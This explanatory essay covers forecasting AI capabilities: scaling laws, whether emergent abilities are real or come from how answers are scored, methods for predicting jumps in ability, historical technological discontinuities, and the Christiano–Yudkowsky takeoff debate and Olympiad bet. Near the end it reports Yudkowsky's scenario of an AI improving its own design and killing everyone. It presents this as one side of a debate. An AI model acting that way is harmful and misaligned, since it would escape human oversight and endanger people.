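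Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, objected that astronomy and climatology already make some long-range predictions. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* summarises his view that what matters is whether the predictions people can make are good enough for their purpose. Popper had already argued that people can predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. Climatology is a better comparison. Its projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit, so they are conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed, and governments find them useful.

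Publishing a forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough points out that capitalists learned about the weaknesses of capitalism from Marx's books, which gave them a chance to prevent the revolution he predicted. A widely believed forecast of imminent human-level AI could attract investment that speeds up its arrival, or prompt regulation that delays it.

Popper's argument is most troubling for forecasts of an ability that depends on one missing idea and shows no measurable progress until someone has that idea. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll believed AGI needs such a breakthrough. If they are right, forecasters can still estimate how often researchers solve problems of that kind, but benchmark trends may give little warning of when AGI will arrive.

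## Why do some abilities appear suddenly when training improves smoothly?

A language model learns by predicting text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The training error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss would be 0.69 if *p* were always 50%, and 0.22 if it were always 80%.

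Developers can closely predict a large model's loss before they train it, but they have much more trouble predicting what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computing power that goes into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted separate formulas for each of the three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

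*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

Here *C* is the resource, such as computing power, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Researchers estimate *L*∞, *A* and *α* from small models. If *α* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the part of the loss above *L*∞ by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving that part would take about a million times as much computing power (2^20).

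The reducible loss falls along a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Researchers can therefore train a few small models and extend the line to predict the loss of a much larger one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The model and its training data have to grow together. A fuller version of the formula has one term for the number of parameters, *N*, and one for the number of training tokens, *D*:

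*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*.

A developer who enlarges the model without adding data shrinks only the first of the two fractions, and soon gains very little.

### Abilities missing from smaller models

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that scaling laws make large investments in AI less risky, because a company can calculate in advance how much it will cost to train a model to a lower loss. But they also collected cases where a specific ability appeared abruptly as models grew.

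Arithmetic was one ability that appeared suddenly as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. On the MMLU exam, where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

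Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to succeeding while the average barely changes.

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples from several model families. Their most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example first, and its scores stayed flat as the model grew. Its developers concluded that further scaling might not help. They suspected the problem was the design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model that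 reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with the same left-to-right design, at 540 billion parameters.

The model size at which an ability appears can change with the model's training and design. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

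Some jumps may also come from large gaps in size between the models tested. The largest Gopher model had about 40 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even steady improvement between those sizes would look abrupt on a chart.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that emergent abilities come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^10.

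| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who counted correct steps would see the model improve all the way down the table, but one who counted finished tasks would see little improvement until accuracy per step passed 70%, and then a steep climb.

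The smooth fall in loss described by a scaling law can also produce a sudden rise in the score on a ten-step task. If the loss on each step is *ℓ*, the model gets a step right with probability *e*^(−*ℓ*) and all ten right with probability *e*^(−10*ℓ*). As *ℓ* falls from 0.69 to 0.01, the score rises from 0.1% to 90%. On tasks with more steps, the loss must fall further before the score rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire these abilities suddenly when only a perfect answer counted. When the researchers instead scored the same answers by how close they were to the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. The smallest models also seemed to have zero accuracy, partly because the tests had too few problems to catch their rare successes. With more problems, every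 model did better than chance.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. This figure is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same answers in several ways. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the right option.

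The team also deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models, for which they knew of no reports of emergence, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Even when each problem has only one step, a model that improves at a constant rate tends to gain points on a benchmark slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This happens because scores can't go below zero or above 100%, and because most benchmarks have a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones.

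Researchers often describe this shape with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), or equivalently *z* = ln(score / (1 − score)).

The quantity *z* represents underlying progress, and it can rise steadily even when the score does not. Raising the score from 2% to 4% increases *z* by 0.71, compared with 0.81 for a rise from 10% to 20% and 0.71 for a rise from 50% to 67%. A gain of two points near the bottom can therefore represent nearly as much progress as a gain of ten or seventeen points higher up. On this scale, the 2022 jump on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% was no larger than a climb from 0.5% to 6.9%, which few people would have noticed.

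However, small gains near zero are hard to measure. A model that can solve 4% of a certain kind of problem will get two or fewer right on a test of 100 about 23% of the time, so a single test may well not distinguish it from a model that can solve 2%. Forecasters need far more problems, or many attempts at each one, to see whether the success rate has begun to rise.

The logistic curve is also an assumption. It fits many benchmarks, but a forecaster who has only a few low scores can't tell how steep the middle of the curve will be, or whether scores will level off well short of 100%.

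### Is the jump real if the whole task is what matters?

Someone who asks an AI system to write a program wants one that runs, so getting nine steps out of ten right may be useless to them. A system that finishes 11% of its tasks is of little use, whereas one that finishes 90% may be worth paying for. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, because the measure that matters to a government may also be all or nothing. If a dangerous task takes ten steps, the public is safe from it as long as models fail at one of them.

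This is consistent with the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues, because skill can improve gradually while usefulness jumps. In the ten-step example, the gradual improvement gives forecasters enough warning. Anyone who knows that accuracy per step has risen from 80% to 90%, and expects 95% next, can predict that the success rate on the whole task will rise from 35% to 60%.

Real tasks seldom have a known number of independent steps. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of ten-step problems and every step wrong on the other 10%. Its accuracy per step is 90%, and it completes 90% of the tasks, rather than the 35% expected if the steps were independent. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also do better than the formula for independent steps predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps aren't really independent, though the approximation reproduced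 the shape of the published jumps.

A smoother score doesn't always remove the jump either. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and it still stayed flat and then rose sharply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines another problem with multiple-choice scores, which is that they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown even faster.

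Wei and his colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and they found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would rise. In a later reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei maintained that the criticisms don't convincingly debunk emergence. He is right that a smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast. But Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case about what is happening in many of the published examples, and forecasters can at least use their explanation to decide what to measure.

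### Sudden learning inside a single training run

Some abilities do seem to arrive abruptly inside the model, however they are scored. Developers saw an early case in 2018 while training the first GPT model. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) recounts that the model's ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative jumped partway through training, though nobody had trained it for that task.

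Whether such a jump happens can depend on chance, because training begins from random parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Zhao et al., 2026) covers models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. Models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the random start, and larger models succeeded more often. The sudden gains came when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

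Averages can hide sudden jumps in ability. If two in ten small models and eight in ten larger ones master a task, the average score rises from about 20% to 80%, even though each model scores close to either 0% or 100%. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once could forecast the average perfectly and still not know whether its own model will master the task.

Researchers may sometimes be able to predict a new ability from earlier changes inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small models with identical settings as they learned induction, the ability to notice a repeated sequence and continue it. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed first. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they had formed this component. Induction typically followed 975 training steps later, or about 15%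 of the whole run.

The researchers then fixed their rule and tested it on two new set-ups. The later ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of one and 9 of 10 runs of the other. But when they built an artificial language in which the early component was useful on its own, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs in which the later ability could not develop. They had to add a second internal sign to avoid this. The method works only if someone knows beforehand which component leads to which ability, and nobody knows this for most abilities of large models.

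### Predicting abilities from smaller models

OpenAI made one of the best-known predictions of this kind, described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Staff used smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They registered the HumanEval forecast before training had finished. For this forecast they used the logarithm of the success rate, averaged over problems of similar difficulty, which turns a sharp rise into something closer to a straight line. The forecast was very accurate for the group of problems whose results OpenAI plotted, the third easiest of six. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI had extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in computing power.

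OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. The method depends on several smaller models solving a problem often enough for researchers to estimate their success rates, so it was least useful for problems that small models couldn't yet do. GPT-4 also reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had got worse as they grew. This test asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out.

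Several groups have since tried to measure ability in models that seem to score zero. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt a problem until they passed. If one model succeeds once in 5,000 tries and a better one succeeds once in 500, an ordinary test gives both of them zero, but repeated attempts reveal the tenfold improvement in success rate.

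#### Using many models at once

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 existing models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They looked for a few underlying abilities that would account for the differences in scores. Three explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, though families differed in how much they gained from the same amount.

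The researchers then modelled the score on a harder task as a logistic curve, where *z* is a weighted sum of the three abilities. They fitted the curve on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and far better than predictions based on computing power alone. Plotting so many models showed that the supposed jumps were steep but smooth curves.

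Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts remained accurate. The same method used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, which have to take many actions in a row.

This is good evidence that many jumps are foreseeable, but the formula only predicts how well a model with given benchmark scores will do on another task. Forecasters usually also want to know when such a model will exist, which requires forecasting the benchmark scores themselves. The method also needs some weaker models that do at least slightly better than chance on that task.

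#### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues wanted to predict a jump from models that hadn't yet left the level of guessing. They used fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, so at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in their instructions. More fine-tuning examples bring the starting point further forward. The researchers described the score as

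score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0).

Performance stays at the floor *B* until the loss *L* falls below the threshold *E*. Researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data to trace how *E* moved, then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

The formula was fitted on models with 3 billion parameters and checked on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, in units of loss. Withholding the better 3-billion-parameter models showed that the amount of warning the method could give varied by test.

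| Test | Extra computing power over which the prediction still worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A company planning a model with ten times the computing power of its last one would get no reliable warning from this. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the LLaMA 2 models solved less than 0.2% of problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

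#### How regular is scaling?

These successes might overstate how well prediction works if researchers mostly report the tasks where it does. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where the score followed a simple formula based on the loss. Not all of the other 28 showed sudden jumps. On some, larger models did worse, or got better and then worse. Others had very noisy scores or no trend.

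Small changes to an experiment could alter the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many abilities are predictable in principle, though it does show that forecasters can't assume a regular trend without checking for one.

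By 2026, forecasting methods had improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, instead of choosing a formula. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. It probably helps less when all the earlier scores are near zero, because it relies on those scores to make its predictions.

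In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed that case by giving models hints. They showed models part of a worked solution, showed them the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored near zero without any. On GSM8K, for example, the models in one family stayed near zero until training used 10^22 calculations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth as many calculations scored above 7%.

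A hint thus acts much like extra computing power. The simplest version of their formula is a logistic curve with

*z* = *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃,

where *C* is the logarithm of computing power and *H* the size of the hint. The version they used adds a floor and a ceiling. After fitting it on small models with many levels of hint, they set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the large model. Using models trained with at most 10^20 calculations, their best variant predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. A standard scaling law was 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low after the researchers added models trained with up to 10^22. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

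That extrapolates a thousandfold from models that could barely do the task, far beyond what fine-tuning had achieved two years earlier. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed, and it needs a correct solution to draw hints from. Their most accurate variant also needs a stronger model as a teacher. Developers can meet these conditions for school mathematics, but nobody can supply hints for an unsolved problem.

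All these methods also require somebody to have thought of the task. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any kind of text, so even its developers may not know most of what it can do. A company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic.

### Abilities added after training

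A scaling law for the loss describes a model at the end of its initial training, but people can later make the same model more capable by changing how they use it. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, a user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues reported that on mathematics word problems this helped only models trained with about 10^23 calculations or more. A researcher who tried it only on smaller models would have concluded that it didn't work.

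A model can complete many more tasks when it checks its work or uses tools, even though its parameters, and therefore its loss, stay the same. The gain can be large because small improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and so completes 35% of ten-step tasks. If it checks its work and repairs half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 95% and it completes 60%. If a calculator or another tool raises the accuracy to 99%, it completes 90%.

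Repeated attempts help too. A model that succeeds 35% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.65^5 = 0.88. This is most useful when there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a test suite for software. Without such a check, a user can take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Google's Minerva solved 33.6% of MATH problems with one attempt each and reached its surprising 50.3% by choosing the most common of many answers, so a substantial part of that jump came after training.

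Forecasters can sometimes predict how much a technique will help once it exists. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models that answered GSM8K questions directly and another to models that used a chain of thought. Using only weaker models, they predicted fairly accurately how much a chain of thought would help stronger ones. As models became more capable, the benefit of a chain of thought grew more than the benefit of self-consistency. But nobody could have fitted the second curve before someone invented chain of thought.

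Developers now build longer reasoning into the models themselves. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and that search through possible solutions when they respond. Their performance depends on this further training and on how long they are allowed to reason, as well as on their loss after initial training. Two models with the same loss after initial training can therefore have very different abilities.

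One response is to forecast a limit instead of a single score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes models with a given amount of initial training, estimates the scores near the top of the range they have reached after further training, and examines how stable this limit is over time. A model that scores well below the limit can probably improve without more initial training. But the limit is based on techniques that developers have already used, so a new technique could raise it for models already in use.

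## How often have other technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI assumes that no sudden advance will carry progress far above it. AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys of AI researchers, looked for such advances in 37 technological trends (38 in some of its documents), from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

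### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then looked for historical data on a measure that each invention might have improved. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, this could be the weight of cotton a worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning it. They didn't finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and they left many out because they couldn't find data.

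A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend, measured in the years of earlier progress that it equals. On a trend that grows exponentially, its size is

*T* × log₂(new record / old record) − *t*,

where *T* is the time the trend used to take to double and *t* is the number of years since the last record. Suppose a trend doubles every ten years and an invention beats the old record eightfold. That is three doublings, or thirty years of progress. If the old record was five years old, five of those thirty years were due anyway, so the discontinuity is 25 years.

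AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. It called one robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record lay well outside any plausible continuation. This judgement ruled out most of the candidates. The team found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, because some affected several trends.

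| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
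| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

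### Nuclear weapons, superconductors and penicillin

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On these rounded figures, they added 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the jump at about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend were treated as a straight line instead of an exponential curve, the jump would be about three million years. It was enormous on any reasonable curve, but the number of years depends heavily on the choice of curve and how slow earlier progress had been.

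This jump was possible because fission was a newly discovered source of energy and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so a much smaller bomb would not have worked. Physicists had warning of the jump, though a chart of earlier explosives would have given none. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could explode with the force of at least a thousand tons of dynamite.

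Superconductors surprised physicists too. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvins (K). By 1973 the record had risen to about 23 K, and physicists thought their theory ruled out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that became a superconductor at around that limit. Its composition astonished specialists, but its temperature was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, followed in 1987 and worked at over 90 K. At the old rate of 0.41 K a year, that rise would have taken about 140 years. Progress afterwards averaged 5.7 K a year.

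AI Impacts also expected to find a jump when penicillin came into use against syphilis, but found none. American deaths from syphilis fell sharply, yet the steepest fall began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and no year's figure was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Patients already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured many more of those who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people probably completed their treatment. Treatment may have suddenly become much easier to endure, but Grace had no figures for this. Her rough impression is that treatment was already improving so fast that penicillin wouldn't stand out. Shortly before penicillin, doctors were still giving patients mercury or deliberately infecting them with malaria.

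### Jumps that come from crossing a threshold

Aeroplanes flew faster and further year by year after 1903, but they had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could cover about 1,600 miles. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes had improved steadily.

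Forecasters could have predicted one of these jumps, in the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic, by following the trends for both planes and rockets. Rockets were improving faster than planes in the 1950s. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and one that can cross an ocean must be many times faster than a plane. The record would therefore leap as soon as rockets had the range.

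### How far the results apply to AI

Large, robust discontinuities occurred in 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied. On average they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, and a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year. But AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

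The number of jumps also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast, so a chart of cost might show no jump in 1945. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so at that rate a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The choice of measure matters in AI too, since a model's training loss can fall smoothly while its arithmetic score jumps.

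Even when the measure stays the same, whether something counts as a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the largest Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Shipbuilders then took around forty years to build anything bigger, so that curve would have been useless for predicting what came next.

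People outside a field can also experience a jump where specialists see none. Western shipbuilders had been improving steamships gradually for decades by 1853, when American steam warships arrived off Japan and threw its government into crisis. Similarly, a few researchers may watch a benchmark score rise for years before a product makes the ability visible to everyone else. Governments and employers have to prepare for the change they will experience, which may be sudden even if researchers have measured steady progress.

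Some of the data suggest that AI should progress more smoothly than the average technology. Product features that weren't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Companies now compete directly to make AI more useful, and when thousands of people are looking for easy improvements, they find them quickly. This argument is weaker for benchmarks that few people are working on, such as MATH before 2022.

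AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years in two trends in AI itself, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet helped start the modern boom in AI, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend. This is weak evidence, because the trend covered only two years.

A forecaster who sees a jump should probably expect faster progress afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

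### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, looked at how common jumps are among technologies that hadn't been picked for being abrupt. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether it had ever jumped suddenly. He thought 19 had and 13 might have. He called 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

His standard was looser than AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust discontinuity. He guessed that a third of his 12 would meet the stricter one, which would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%. The guess is reasonable, since AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found large, robust discontinuities in three.

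Sempere acknowledges weaknesses in his method. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspects his interest in sudden leaps made him see too many. The editors who wrote the list may have favoured famous inventions and those from English-speaking countries. But he thinks AI Impacts' demand for clear data excludes real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing in Europe.

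He also estimated that if a technology has a big jump at some point, the chance of it happening in any one year is about 1%. This figure depends on where he started counting. The average wait was 1,055 years when measured from each technology's origins, but 88 years when he left out printing and started no earlier than 1750. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, and the yearly chance, if there is one, to about 2%. He says he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

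In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a written debate about AI, Sempere objected that his base rate was much higher than the 5% the participants kept mentioning. But his rate covers a technology's entire history, whereas they were discussing a jump during the period when AI reaches roughly human level. If that period lasts five years, his general figures imply a 0.4% to 1.2% chance of a big jump within it, and his higher estimates for AI imply about 3%. These numbers assume that a jump is equally likely in every year, which would be wrong if, for example, AI begins to speed up AI research around then.

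AI Impacts took a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The group knew of no compelling argument that AI was more likely to jump than other technologies, but considered the question open because many people who had studied it disagreed.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual and abrupt progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who disagree. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had. Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even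 this gradual path would require growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today's.

His main argument is that developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an extremely intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already be valuable enough to transform the economy, so the extremely intelligent one would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. Developers are trying to make AI useful, and people usually make steady progress on what they are trying to improve.

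Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first, but he doesn't think they must have a nearly proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost complete and produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they haven't achieved a tenth of what humans have. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to limit the economic effects of moderately capable AI. He thinks an AI might then improve its own design or cross some other threshold, and kill everyone while the economy was still growing at about 5% a year.

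Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness in building technology, so the gap between them and humans is a poor guide to what engineers will produce. Yudkowsky answers that the gap still shows that a small change in design can bring a huge increase in general ability. Their disagreement depends mainly on how much better AI has to become before small improvements have such large effects, which neither can say.

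In a later exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked for any example other than nuclear weapons of a technology with such a sudden impact. AI Impacts' list contains few. The *Great Eastern* lost money, the first telegraph cable failed after about a month, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The second telegraph cable is probably the best candidate. The list supports Christiano's claim that sudden changes on this scale are rare, but it doesn't show whether AI will be an exception.

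### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. They staked their reputations as forecasters instead of money.

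AI systems from OpenAI and Google won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. The outcome carried 3.6 bits of surprise under his forecast and 2.6 under Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky did better by one bit. Based on this evidence alone, a reader who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky's view two thirds of the weight. Christiano suggested that even this might be too large an adjustment, since neither had thought about the question for long. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit, because both had considered that outcome more likely.

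Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem turned out better. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, normally the hardest. Google's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, because problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so we can't compare the two forecasters on it.

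Christiano had written beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise in AI's power, from about 30% to 50%, and his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. For these probabilities to be consistent, he would have had to lower the 30% to about 28% if no AI had won. But he thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs and there was almost no trend to extend.

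The medal also depended partly on luck. Some years' problems suit computers much better than others, and in some years four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. In 2025 both systems scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. With one point less, each would have earned silver, and Yudkowsky would have received no credit.

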